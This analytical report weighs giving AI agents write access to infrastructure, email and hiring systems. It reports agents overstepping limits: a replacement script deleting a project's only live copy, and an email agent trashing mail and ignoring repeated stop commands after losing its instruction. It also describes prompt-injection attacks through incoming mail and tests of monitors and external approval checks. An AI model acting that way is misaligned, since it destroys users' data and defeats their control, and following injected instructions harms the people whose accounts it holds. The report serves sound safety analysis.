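The objection is right about speed, rights and repetition, but a programmer can read a fixed script and test it on a copy before it touches anything important, and the script will normally do the same thing under the same conditions. An agent decides what to do as it goes along. In the September incident, the existing script couldn't refresh the mirror but left the live files in place. The files were lost when the agent wrote a replacement script and ran it where it could reach the only current copy of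 the project. Mitchell and colleagues add that agents can behave differently even in similar situations, so a successful test of an agent is weaker evidence about its next run.

Attackers can also manipulate an agent through prompt injection, which places commands in the data the agent reads. Most scripts don't mistake data for commands, and a programmer can usually fix those that do by keeping the two apart, but there is no equally reliable fix for prompt injection.

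These differences matter most when an agent can invent its own steps. If it only drafts a script, and a person tests the script before running it, the company is using ordinary automation that was written faster. The same is largely true if the agent can only choose among a few operations that engineers have already tested, although it may still choose the wrong one. A company that lets scripts run those operations would need another reason to refuse them to an agent, such as evidence that it chooses badly or that attackers can influence its choices.

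## The case for letting agents make changes within limits

Some engineers who run large computer systems would let AI agents make changes to those systems if the company decides in advance which changes an agent may make and keeps a way to stop it. They see agents as a new kind of automation that familiar safeguards apply to, and argue that refusing agents write access has its own drawbacks.

*AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, sets out a detailed version of this view. At Google, site reliability engineers, who keep the company's services running, use an agent called AI Operator to respond to alerts. The agent investigates an incident and picks a remedy, such as diverting traffic away from a failing group of servers. To carry out the remedy, it must send a request to a separate control system, which has a list of permitted operations. That system does a dry run to predict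 the effects, confirms that the request relates to an open incident, and checks for conflicting changes.

For minor incidents, the change then goes ahead without anyone's approval. An engineer must approve critical operations and any request that looks unusually risky at that moment. Engineers also have a "red button" that pauses all the agents' actions or withdraws their right to act alone. A new agent starts by proposing changes, and may act alone on a type of incident only after its answers have matched those of human experts often enough.

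*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run networks and IT systems, sets a similar limit, separating actions with well-tested rollback from those with lasting side effects, such as permanent configuration edits. These limits would exclude many of the actions that most worry Nagaraj and Lee.

### Whether these are ordinary access failures

An agent can do only what its credentials allow, so overly broad permissions explain much of the damage agents do. The Financial Times blamed an outage in December 2025 on Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, but Amazon attributed it to a misconfigured role, or set of permissions, and said the same could happen with any developer tool or manual action. A spokesperson told The Stack that the outage was "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue", and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default.

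An access role that lets one engineer's tool take down a live service is dangerous whoever uses it, and narrowing the role also protects against typing errors and stolen passwords. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with CISA and four other agencies, advises companies to manage agents within their existing security frameworks because AI systems are fundamentally IT systems. Papapanagiotou and colleagues go further and want infrastructure tools that can't take down production on their own, whether a person or an agent is using them.

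But Amazon's argument explains only why the damage was possible. With a conventional tool, someone has to choose the harmful command, whereas an agent can choose it without being told to. Gizmodo concedes that a person could have made the same error, but replies that in this case a person didn't. An engineer might hold an overly broad role for years without causing trouble because they know which commands to avoid. The same role can be unsafe for an agent, which may try commands the engineer would never consider.

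The six agencies recognise this difference, warning that rules designed for people don't always work for agents. They recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Like Amazon, they favour tighter permissions, but they don't treat an agent as just another tool.

According to The Decoder, Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. That is the right comparison, but Amazon's public statement gives no error rates for people or agents.

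Amazon has a commercial reason to blame the user. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* points out that the company sells Kiro by subscription and set a goal for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. If an engineer's permissions were at fault, Amazon doesn't need to change the product, and customers are responsible for configuring their own roles. The employees who spoke to the Financial Times may have had their own motives, since Gizmodo reports that Amazon's engineers would rather use rival tools. Outsiders can't check either account without the logs.

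Amazon's response to the outage also leaves open whether access was the only problem. The company introduced mandatory peer review for production access, but The Stack notes that it didn't say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers agents. This is an ordinary access fix if a colleague approves who gets access, but if the colleague has to approve what an agent does with that access, Amazon has accepted that the choice of action matters too.

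A later incident at Amazon gives some support to letting agents make changes within limits. In March 2026, after several outages of its shopping site, Amazon said that one incident involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. If so, limiting AI to advice did not prevent the problem. The cause of this incident is also disputed, however. Fortune (2026) relays a Financial Times report that an internal document for a meeting first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that the reference had disappeared by the time the meeting took place. Amazon may have been correcting a mistake or playing down the role of AI.

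### What companies gain when agents act

If an agent can only recommend a repair, an engineer still has to read the recommendation, decide whether to follow it and make the repair, perhaps at three in the morning. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect AI to help programmers produce up to four times as many code changes. They argue that the cost of running Google's services will stay steady only if agents can fix incidents themselves.

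Two other companies have published figures on faster repairs. *How we build and use Azure SRE Agent with agentic workflows* (AbdulAziz, 2026) describes Microsoft's agent for cloud operations. *How Agentforce Empowered Incident Response Automation to Cut Common Resolution Time* (Donoghue) describes a system at the software company Salesforce. Most figures in the table measure time to mitigation, the time it takes to stop an incident from affecting users.

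| Source | What the AI does | Reported gain | Who makes the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papapanagiotou and colleagues | Suggests a likely cause | 10% less time to mitigation | An engineer |
| Papapanagiotou and colleagues | Builds a dashboard of evidence for the incident | About 44% less time to mitigation | An engineer |
| Donoghue | Diagnoses the incident and prepares the repair | About 70–80% less response time for common major incidents | A person, with one click |
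| AbdulAziz | Investigates and sometimes repairs | 3 minutes, against an average of 40.5 hours with people alone | The agent or a person |

The 10% figure is the most reliable because Google compared incidents with and without the suggestions, but that gain came from advice. AI Operator, which does make changes, has run on thousands of incidents, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't report how much time it saved or how often it made things worse. Salesforce's gain was much larger, but a person still started the repair.

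Microsoft's figure is the only one that may include a large gain from letting an agent act alone. It implies that repairs became 810 times faster, but AbdulAziz doesn't show that the two groups of incidents were equally difficult. If the agent handles routine problems and people get the rest, or if a few incidents that lasted weeks raised the human average, much of the difference doesn't come from write access.

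Microsoft's other figures, all from posts promoting the product, are hard to reconcile. AbdulAziz reports that the agent handled over 35,000 incidents autonomously and saved over 50,000 developer hours in nine months. In its launch announcement, Microsoft gave the same number of incidents but said the agent saved over 20,000 hours a month, which would come to over 180,000 in nine months. Rapid growth could explain part of the gap. By August, Microsoft's *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (2026) put the total at over 1.5 million incidents, with "up to 50%" resolved without human intervention, a figure that could describe the best month or the best team.

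These figures make a good case for using AI in repairs, but a weaker one for letting it act without human approval. Skipping approval saves only the time the agent would have spent waiting for an answer, which may be a minute when an engineer is already watching or an hour when everyone is asleep. Microsoft sells some agents that can make changes and others that can't. GeekWire reports that its Observability Agent, for example, investigates incidents but doesn't restart anything or change configurations.

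### What it costs to withhold access

Delays in making necessary changes also put critical systems at risk, so keeping agents out doesn't keep those systems safe. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* summarises Verizon's study of more than 22,000 security breaches in the year to October 2025. Attackers got in by exploiting software flaws in 31% of cases where the entry point was known, up from 20% a year earlier. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of those already under attack, down from 38%. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days.

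The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* uses the same data to argue that flaws are increasing while organisations' capacity to fix them stagnates. An agent that could install and test fixes around the clock might help with the backlog.

But the data don't show how much of the 43 days organisations spend waiting for someone to install a fix that is ready. Some of the time may go on testing, or on finding an hour when a hospital can restart its servers. Ordinary software can also install routine updates automatically, so an agent helps mainly in cases that need judgement.

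Those cases carry their own risks. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a hypothetical update agent with write access to every company device. A malicious insider asks it to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, deleting evidence that investigators might need. The agencies also warn that an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible might turn off security updates to avoid restarts.

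A company can compare the cost of delay with the cost of a wrong change. Suppose an outage costs c dollars a minute and the agent would wait t minutes for approval. Letting it act at once saves c × t. Let L be the loss from a harmful change, and r the share of incidents in which an approver would have stopped the agent from making one. Acting at once is cheaper on average if r × L is less than c × t.

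If an outage costs $1,000 a minute and approval takes ten minutes, for example, acting at once saves $10,000. If a harmful change costs $50,000 to repair, the agent saves money on average as long as fewer than 20% of its changes are harmful. If the repair costs $1 million, the share has to be below 1%. If one such loss would bankrupt a company, the company shouldn't rely on the average, as Nagaraj and Lee argue. The case for letting agents restart servers during an outage is therefore much stronger than the case for letting them delete data.

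Speed can also create the problems it's supposed to solve. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes the security consultant Lukasz Olejnik, who accepts that companies will deploy AI but objects to "speed for its own sake". He worries that AI produces code faster than companies can check and deploy it safely. If more AI-written changes cause more outages, part of the benefit of repair agents will be fixing problems that other AI caused.

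### Being able to intervene

Anthropic opposes rules that would require a person to approve every action an agent takes, arguing that they would slow people down without necessarily making anyone safer. It says effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters". The company found that experienced users of its coding agent approve fewer actions individually but interrupt the agent more often.

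Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes a possible replacement for step-by-step approval on longer jobs, in which the agent presents a plan for the user to edit and approve. The user can then stop the work at any point. Anthropic says that people sometimes tune out repeated prompts and would usually rather judge the whole plan.

This works only if there is time to intervene. The script in the September 2026 incident finished in 103 seconds. Approving a plan beforehand might not have helped either, because the agent wrote that script only after the original method failed. The six agencies warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. Google's red button would also be too late if the first action does all the damage.

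Anthropic's evidence also comes mostly from programming, where people can test code before they release it. The company acknowledges that users may be slower to move away from approvals in fields where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it. A recruiter can't run a test to find out whether an agent rejected the right candidate. Anthropic also sells agents, and approval requirements make them less convenient to use.

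Anthropic's argument is strongest against a rule that people must approve every file edit, because such a rule could use up the attention they need for the few edits that matter. But requiring approval only for irreversible actions would avoid most of that burden, and Anthropic's own permission settings allow it.

### Where the two views part

Supporters of write access accept limits on it, and many critics accept agents making reversible changes. The two sides disagree about four factual questions, and the answers may differ between an inbox and a telecoms network.

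The case for letting an agent make a change is stronger when people can undo it. Engineers can restart a server, but a company can't take back a rejection letter that a candidate has read. Recovery drills would be good evidence that a type of change is reversible, especially if staff had to discover the mistake themselves and restore the system from copies the agent couldn't reach. Repeated success should make critics more willing to allow that type of change, while supporters should reconsider if supposedly reversible changes turn out to be permanent. A rollback also erases good changes made after the mistake, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that this will become a bigger problem as AI increases the number of changes.

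A fair test of how often agents err compared with people would give both the same tasks and permissions, and count harmful changes rather than failed tasks. It would also need many trials. If an agent makes no harmful changes in 3,000 independent trials, a researcher can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. Showing that it's below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a harmful change. A low rate in realistic conditions, including attacks, would weaken the case for withholding access, while a rate well above that of people would undermine the claim that agents are like any other tool.

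A company could test whether human approval works by slipping harmful proposals into its reviewers' normal workload and counting how many they stop. If reviewers catch nearly all of them, critics could accept more write access with approval, and supporters would have less reason to call approval needless friction. If reviewers miss many, that would strengthen both Anthropic's objection to mandatory approval and the case for denying agents the most dangerous permissions, because the company could not rely on reviewers to catch harmful changes.

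To find out whether permissions and recovery limit the loss, testers could try to push an agent beyond its permissions, and investigators could record whether the damage in real incidents stayed within the expected limits. Critics should soften their objections if the limits hold and the agent can still do useful work. If agents keep finding other credentials, or reach the backups as well as the live data, supporters can't rely on those limits to make write access safe.

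## Email

Several companies now offer AI agents that work inside a personal mailbox, so people with no technical training have to decide how much write access to give them. The restrictions on these agents have loosened quickly. In July 2025, ChatGPT's agent could send an email only in "Watch Mode", an extra layer of monitoring, as The Decoder reported. About a year later, ChatGPT could send mail from a connected Gmail or Outlook account without the user opening either, though it couldn't attach files, according to TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature*. By the end of 2026, people could leave an agent working in their inbox all day.

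### Who can send, file and delete

OpenAI launched its always-on agents, called Dots, in September 2026. They can send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026). On 2 December, OpenAI extended access from subscribers paying $100 a month to those paying $20, and to users in Europe. Forlini doesn't say how many people use Dots.

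According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users decide what a dot may do on its own and can add custom rules, and a separate check takes place before it acts. OpenAI has also trained dots not to change passwords or transfer money between accounts (Wright, *With Dots, OpenAI Wants You to Stop Being Afraid*, 2026). In an early test, the journalist Casey Newton's dot declined a radio invitation that clashed with his schedule, drafted an email to a lawyer and answered a bookkeeper's questions (*OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day*, 2026).

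Since December, a ChatGPT dot can sign in to websites with the user's saved passwords. The user has to approve the login, but the dot then stays signed in until the session expires, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). One approval can therefore cover many later actions. On a webmail site, the dot can delete the user's email unless one of OpenAI's other checks stops it.

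For apps connected to ChatGPT, OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four settings, though not every account offers all of them.

| Setting | Reading mail | Changing or sending mail |
|---|---|---|
| Always ask | ChatGPT asks first | ChatGPT asks first |
| Allow read actions | No approval needed | ChatGPT asks first |
| Allow low-risk actions | No approval needed if low-risk | Low-risk changes go ahead; ChatGPT may ask about others or refuse them |
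| Allow all actions | No approval needed | Supported actions go ahead |

OpenAI says that sending email may need extra review, and its safety protections can block an action that the user's settings allow. The tools may also do less than the settings suggest. ChatGPT's Gmail connector sends replies one at a time after the user approves them, and can't delete or file mail, according to *How to Connect Gmail to ChatGPT* (Timms, 2026).

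ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for longer jobs, also connects to email. Users can approve important actions as it works, and another OpenAI model checks those actions before they run, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*. When ChatGPT Work launched, more than five million people a week were using Codex, the software it is built on, including over a million who used it for tasks outside programming. OpenAI also lets users create a task that starts when a new Gmail message arrives, and they can limit the trigger to certain senders or subjects.

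Meta's rival agent, Muse, is free, and the company plans to fund it by taking a cut of transactions. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Some of those people may never have connected a mailbox or returned after the first day. Muse and Dots both run on virtual computers in the cloud, which helps protect the files on a user's own machine but not the mailbox the user connects.

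Anthropic's Claude can write and send emails without approval if the user allows it, according to Engadget's *Claude can help manage your email inbox*. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) describes the assistants in Google's Gmail and Microsoft's Outlook as summarising conversations, drafting replies and flagging suspicious messages. Google's connector for outside agents, described earlier, can label mail and save drafts but has no tool for sending.

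OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people can run on their own computers. Its owner decides what it may do and has to set up the restrictions. Bret Greenstein, chief AI officer at the consulting firm West Monroe, said that OpenClaw "shouldn't feel safe for most people" (Goldman, 2026, *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*).

Greenstein nevertheless sees the appeal of letting agents send email. He asked one to get his clothes to the dry cleaner, and it emailed the cleaner, agreed a time, checked the doorbell camera to confirm the pickup and told him when the job was done. An agent that could only write drafts would have needed him to send each email. But he wasn't sure he would let an agent answer customer feedback while he slept. A muddled email to a customer could do more harm than one to a dry cleaner, because the customer might leave.

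### Why a mailbox is sensitive

When an agent reads a mailbox, anyone who knows the address can send the agent text. OpenClaw's developers warn that this is true even if the owner is the only person who can message the agent directly. If new mail triggers a task, a stranger can also choose when the agent runs, unless the owner has limited the task to known senders.

An email agent sends messages in its owner's name. It might invent a fact or forward something the owner never meant to share, and the recipient may act on the message before the owner knows it exists.

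The mailbox also gives access to other accounts, because many websites let people reset a password through an emailed link. An attacker could request a reset for someone's shopping account and then try to get the agent to forward the link. Training an agent not to change passwords may not prevent this, because the attacker changes the password and the agent only forwards an email.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) acknowledges that the company's browser agent becomes a more valuable target as it gets more done. The same is likely true of a mail agent, because each new permission makes it more useful to its owner and to anyone who can trick it.

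### Attacks through incoming mail

An attacker can try prompt injection on a mail agent just by sending its owner an email. In a 2025 attack that outside researchers reported to OpenAI, an email of routine work reminders also contained a claim that the assistant had full authorisation to look up an employee's details and submit them to another system. The attack could work even if the user had only asked an agent to go through their email.

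OpenAI warns that an instruction such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed" makes these attacks easier. With an instruction this broad, almost any request in an email can look like part of the task. An agent asked only to list today's meetings has less reason to look up an employee.

Litvak measured how often mail agents fall for ordinary phishing, meaning messages that trick people into giving away passwords or other access. The test used 2,000 artificial emails, half of them phishing messages with real malicious links. Eleven models each decided whether to proceed with or block the links in every email under ten sets of standing instructions, making 220,000 decisions in total. GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, let through less than 1% of the phishing messages when its instructions put security first, and 97% when they emphasised efficiency.

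Litvak then told the models to check whether the sender's web domain matched the domain in the link. At best, they caught 93.7% of phishing while wrongly blocking 3.8% of legitimate mail. But an attacker can register a domain and use it for both the sender's address and the link, and the detection rate fell by up to half against such messages. Litvak examined the models' longer explanations for letting these messages through, and 98% were consistent with the instruction to compare domains.

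These figures don't predict how often Dots or Muse will fail. Newer models may be less sensitive to wording, and phishing aimed at people differs from instructions aimed at an agent. The false alarm rate would probably be higher than 3.8% in a real inbox, because 98.4% of the legitimate emails in the test had matching domains, whereas real companies often link to outside services for documents or meetings.

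The test shows that a safe result with one set of instructions may not carry over to another set or another model. The same instructions caused about ten times as many false alarms on some models as on others. OpenAI now sends Dots' tasks to different models to save computing power, Forlini reports, so a rule that works well on one task may work less well on the next.

OpenAI reports better results from having a separate model review the agent's actions. According to The Next Web, the reviewer for ChatGPT Work blocked every attempt to extract protected data in the company's attack tests, including kinds of attack that were not in its training. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of attempts. If there were 50, a reviewer that misses nearly 6% of attacks would still have about a one in twenty chance of blocking them all.

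Attackers can also keep trying until something works, which is why Willison argues that in security "99% is a failing grade". When ChatGPT's agent launched, OpenAI's security chief admitted that prompt injection remains unsolved, and Willison welcomed the admission.

### Summer Yue's inbox

A mail agent can do damage without an attacker. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety and alignment at Meta, was using OpenClaw to sort her email. The agent ran on a Mac mini, and she messaged it from her phone. It had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox.

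Yue then used the agent on her real inbox. According to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduces, she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". The inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, the automatic summarising of a long conversation, and Yue said her instruction got lost in the process.

The agent continued the task but stopped waiting for permission. Yue's screenshot includes a command, with the comment "Nuclear option", to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of messages to keep. At 6:00 pm, she asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 she told it to stop, and at 6:03 she told it to stop again, in capitals. The agent kept issuing commands, including one with a comment about looping until it had cleared everything old. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she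 ran to the Mac mini and stopped it there.

Accounts differ on how much mail Yue lost. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that it "attempted to delete" emails. The posts that Willison reproduces give no number. The visible commands refer to the trash, so she could probably have recovered whatever they removed.

The weeks of testing missed the problem, and another month would have missed it too, because the test inbox was too small to need compaction. Suppose a model can take in 200,000 tokens, the word fragments in which it reads text, and each email takes up 500. A test inbox of 50 emails uses 25,000 tokens, so the software doesn't have to summarise anything. An inbox of 5,000 emails uses 2.5 million, enough to fill the available space about 12 times. If each summary had a 95% chance of keeping the instruction,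 the instruction would have a 54% chance of surviving all 12. These numbers are invented, but they show how an agent can be reliable on a small job and unreliable on a larger version of the same job.

Yue didn't explain in her posts why the stop messages failed. An agent's model receives a new message only when the software adds it to the next prompt, so the messages may have been waiting in a queue. The model may also have received them and carried on. Either way, the messages could work only if the model read and followed them. Ending the program worked because it stopped the agent regardless of the model's output.

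### An instruction is not a permission boundary

Yue told the agent to wait, but it could still delete mail. Making suggestions requires only read access. With a read-only credential, the agent couldn't have deleted any messages, even if it forgot the instruction. Yue called her error a "rookie mistake". If someone who works on AI safety can make it, people who set up a free agent in a few minutes probably can too.

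This supports the view that many agent failures are access failures. But Yue presumably wanted the agent to delete mail once she had agreed to its suggestions, and with permanent read-only access she would have had to do that herself. The software around the model could have let the agent delete mail and still protected her inbox by holding every deletion until she approved it. Compaction can remove a sentence from a conversation, but it would not have affected this rule, which would have been in a separate program.

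The developers of TendBot, an email and calendar assistant, came to the same conclusion after attacking their own product. *We Tried Prompt-Based AI Safety and It Failed* (Appelgren, 2026) reports that they had written careful rules about when the assistant should ask permission, but it ignored all of them under prompt injection. They then moved the approval step outside the model. The company sells the resulting product, but other developers can easily repeat the test on their own assistants.

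Nylas, which provides email tools for developers, also recommends controls that run outside the model. A separate program can keep a list of permitted recipients, cap the number of messages an hour and block an action if a check stops working. Nylas would send the riskiest 5% to 10% of actions to a person, such as a message to a new domain or a reply in a legal discussion. If an agent takes 200 actions a day, that person would review 10 to 20 of them and could probably read each one properly.

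### What can be undone

The damage from a mail agent depends heavily on whether it moves messages around or sends information out.

| Action | Can anyone undo it? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Archiving or labelling mail | Yes | Working out which messages the agent changed |
| Moving mail to the trash | Yes, for 30 days in Gmail | Noticing in time |
| Deleting mail permanently | In a company Gmail account, an administrator can for 25 days | A personal account has no administrator |
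| Sending a message | No, once someone has read it | A correction may come too late |
| Disclosing private information | No | The recipient can keep or copy it |

An emptied inbox may be easier to put right than a single wrong email, even though it looks more alarming. Yue's agent may have moved a lot of mail to a place where she could still find it. But Muse reportedly gave out a user's home address without his permission, as Wright notes, and no one can undo that disclosure.

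An agent's action may have permanent effects even if people can undo the action itself. If an agent archives a job offer and the owner finds it after the deadline, the owner may no longer be able to accept it. The risk is greatest with mail the owner hasn't read, because they don't know to look for it. An owner could reduce the risk by letting the agent archive only messages the owner has already opened.

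Sending mail needs stricter control. Goldman interviewed Breeanna Whitehead, an AI consultant, one of whose clients wanted to automate all communication with investors. The agent drafted emails well but couldn't detect when a funder was losing interest, so a person had to decide whether to send each one. For routine mail, software could instead hold the agent's messages for ten minutes so that the owner has time to cancel them. Neither measure stops information from leaving by another route, such as a web request.

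## Hiring and personnel systems

A hiring agent acts on job applicants who never chose to use it, whereas the main risk from an email agent is to its own user's mailbox. Recruiters keep applications in an applicant tracking system, a database that holds each candidate's documents, messages and status, such as "interview" or "rejected". An agent with write access to that database can end someone's application by changing only the status field.

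*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI in recruitment, treats agents that can take consequential outside actions as a separate class that needs its own evidence on permissions, irreversible effects, human approval and recovery. It recommends judging every step an agent takes as well as its final report. Sending a message to the wrong person is still a failure, even if the agent goes on to produce a good shortlist.

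### Finding and messaging candidates

LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant, an agent for recruiters, recommends candidates and helps contact them. AI Agent Index's *LinkedIn Talent Agents*, an entry from 2024, lists only browsing LinkedIn and presenting recommendations, but Reworked reported at the launch that the agent would also handle outreach and, if the candidate agreed, pre-vetting. Hiring Assistant went on sale to all customers in September 2025, and ERE describes its pre-screening as automated and its outreach as partly automated. Computer Weekly describes a supervising agent that hands tasks to other agents, which search LinkedIn, query the employer's applicant tracking system or write messages.

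In October 2026, LinkedIn announced a second version of the agent and said that pre-screening takes a median of six minutes. During pre-screening, the agent collects answers from candidates, which goes beyond recommending them to a recruiter. LinkedIn limits Hiring Pro, a tool for hiring managers, more tightly. Hiring Pro drafts messages for a person to review, and Social Media Today reports a maximum of five per job, so a bad draft can reach only a few people even if the manager approves it without reading it.

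LinkedIn says more than 20,000 companies used its hiring agents in their first year of general availability. Independent figures are scarce. Human resources accounted for very little of Stein's count of public agent tools, but that count leaves out agents built into commercial products like LinkedIn's.

### Ranking and rejecting

An agent can decide a lot without changing any records. LinkedIn says that recruiters who use Hiring Assistant find qualified candidates while reviewing 83% fewer profiles, so 83 of every 100 profiles they used to read would now go unread. LinkedIn also reports that applicants with its top rating are 2.6 times as likely to get an interview as those with lower ratings. This may be because the ratings are good or because recruiters follow them regardless. An employer could find out by hiding the ratings from some of its recruiters.

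Workday sells personnel software to more than 11,500 organisations. Its Candidate Skills Match tool compares an application with the job posting and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). Two other Workday features also assist recruiters: one measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and the other finds past applicants to consider. All three make recommendations, and a tool that only produces a rating isn't an agent as this report uses the term.

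A person or a program then acts on the rating. The court order quotes Workday's website as offering to save time by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". To recruiters, dispositioning means recording the outcome of an application, which is often a rejection. Workday maintains that its AI can't reject anyone without some participation by the employer. That could mean a recruiter rejecting each candidate individually, or an employer choosing a setting once that applies to thousands of people.

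Some agents already make changes at the interview stage. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026), a catalogue of business agents, includes one that interviews candidates by voice or video and another that schedules and reschedules interview panels "without human intervention". If the scheduling agent gets a time zone wrong and the candidate misses the interview, the employer can offer another time. But if the database records only that the candidate didn't turn up, the next person to read it will blame the candidate.

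### One rule and 20,000 applications

Suppose an employer receives 20,000 applications a year and tells an agent to reject people without recent experience. The agent wrongly rejects anyone with a gap of more than six months between jobs. If 12% of applicants have such a gap, the agent rejects 2,400 people. If one in ten of them would otherwise have got an interview, 240 people miss an interview because of the error.

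A recruiter who misread the same instruction while handling 500 applications would reject 60 people, but other recruiters might read it correctly. The agent applies its misreading to every application, much as copies of one model can all repeat a mistake.

The employer may never notice the error, because it still fills its jobs, and the applicants probably won't notice either. According to Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), lawyers suing Workday cite a company witness's testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's software in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers. Roughly 12 in 13 applications therefore didn't lead to an offer, so a rejected applicant has little reason to suspect an error.

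The rule can also affect some groups more than others. Suppose half the applicants are women, and 16% of the women and 8% of the men have a gap. If 10% of each group would otherwise have got an interview, the rule cuts that to 8.4% of women and 9.2% of men. A common US rule of thumb is that a ratio below 80% between two groups' rates is a warning sign. Here the women's rate is 91% of the men's, so a routine check would miss the problem even though the rule rejects twice as many women as men.

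### What a test of speed leaves out

In *AI-Driven Decision-Making System for Hiring Process*, Filatova and Zelenchuk (2025) tested cooperating AI agents on 64 real applicants for a mid-level Python programming job. The agents built a profile of each applicant from documents and video, checked it against public information, and scored technical and cultural fit, deducting points for risks. A person made the final decision. The system took 1.70 hours per qualified candidate, 49% less than the 3.33 hours an experienced recruiter took.

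That is a large saving, but the test covered one job, and one experienced recruiter supplied the main comparison. Hours per qualified candidate also fall if a system labels more people qualified, even if it works no faster. The time saved doesn't show how many suitable people the system turned away, which matters more to a rejected applicant, or whether it treated different groups equally.

### Mobley v. Workday

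A lawsuit against Workday may establish when a supplier is responsible for screening that goes wrong. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023, alleging that employers using Workday's tools had rejected him for more than 100 jobs. The plaintiffs say some rejections came within hours, and they question whether anyone read the applications. A simple filter set by an employer, such as a required licence, can reject applicants just as quickly, so a fast rejection doesn't show that AI was responsible.

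*The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) explains that the court allows applicants to sue Workday as an agent of the employers, in the legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf. These claims can cover what Workday's own AI does, but not screening on criteria that an employer chose.

The court has not decided whether the tools discriminate. The judge rejected the claim that Workday discriminated intentionally, but allowed the case to continue under disparate impact, which can make a seemingly neutral practice unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group. In May 2025, the court provisionally let applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim as a group. In June 2026, it refused to dismiss claims under California law, because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of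 AI Bias Suit*.

The parties now dispute whether applicants can sue together. In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked to bring their claims of race, sex, age and disability discrimination as a class action. On 10 November, Workday opposed this and asked the court to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Judge Rita Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

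Workday argues that employers make the decisions and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined the lawsuit. It adds that applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. If those counts are right, about 18% of these employers had turned one on. Workday is defending itself, and the employers aren't a random sample, but this figure is more useful than a sales figure because the plaintiffs can challenge it in court.

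The matching outcomes are weak evidence that the AI made no difference. People joined the case because employers had turned them down, so they would report rejections from both groups even if the AI had lowered their chances. A better test would compare how often similar applicants above and below 40 got interviews, with the features on and off. Workday says the data obtained in the case contain no ages. Strydom reports that the court refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because the data belong to those customers.

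### Human bias and missing records

People who favour AI screening can fairly reply that recruiters are also biased and leave fewer records. Researchers have sent employers made-up applications that differ mainly in the applicant's name, and found that employers reply less often to applicants with distinctively Black names. A recruiter who rejects someone after a quick glance may not write down a reason, while LinkedIn told HR Dive that it logs and audits every action Hiring Assistant takes.

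An AI screen is also easier to test than a recruiter. Charles River Associates' *Workday Case Shows Auditing AI Hiring Tools Is Crucial* (2025) recommends changing a candidate's race or gender in past applications and checking whether the system's recommendation changes. The test is less clean with a recruiter, who may remember the first version. But it can miss indirect clues if the auditor changes only the field for race. Mobley's CV, for example, lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which the plaintiffs say could have indicated his race.

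Good records can also make errors much easier to find. In the example above, the agent wrongly rejected 240 of the 18,240 people who didn't get an interview, or 1.3%. A reviewer who read rejected applications at random would need to read about 230 for a 95% chance of finding at least one of those 240. If the agent recorded its reason for each rejection, the reviewer could read only the applications it rejected for gaps, where one in ten applicants was suitable, and 30 would be enough for the same chance.

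The argument about records therefore supports AI screening only if someone examines those records. Applicants usually can't, and the Workday case shows that even a lawsuit may not bring the records together. To show that AI screening is fairer than human screening, an employer would have to compare the two on the same applicants, because evidence of human bias isn't enough.

### European rules, postponed

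The EU's AI Act would make some of these checks compulsory. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including filtering job applications, evaluating candidates, and making decisions about promotion or dismissal. As adopted in 2024, the Act requires human oversight and logs for systems used in these ways, and employers must tell people when a system helps make a decision about them.

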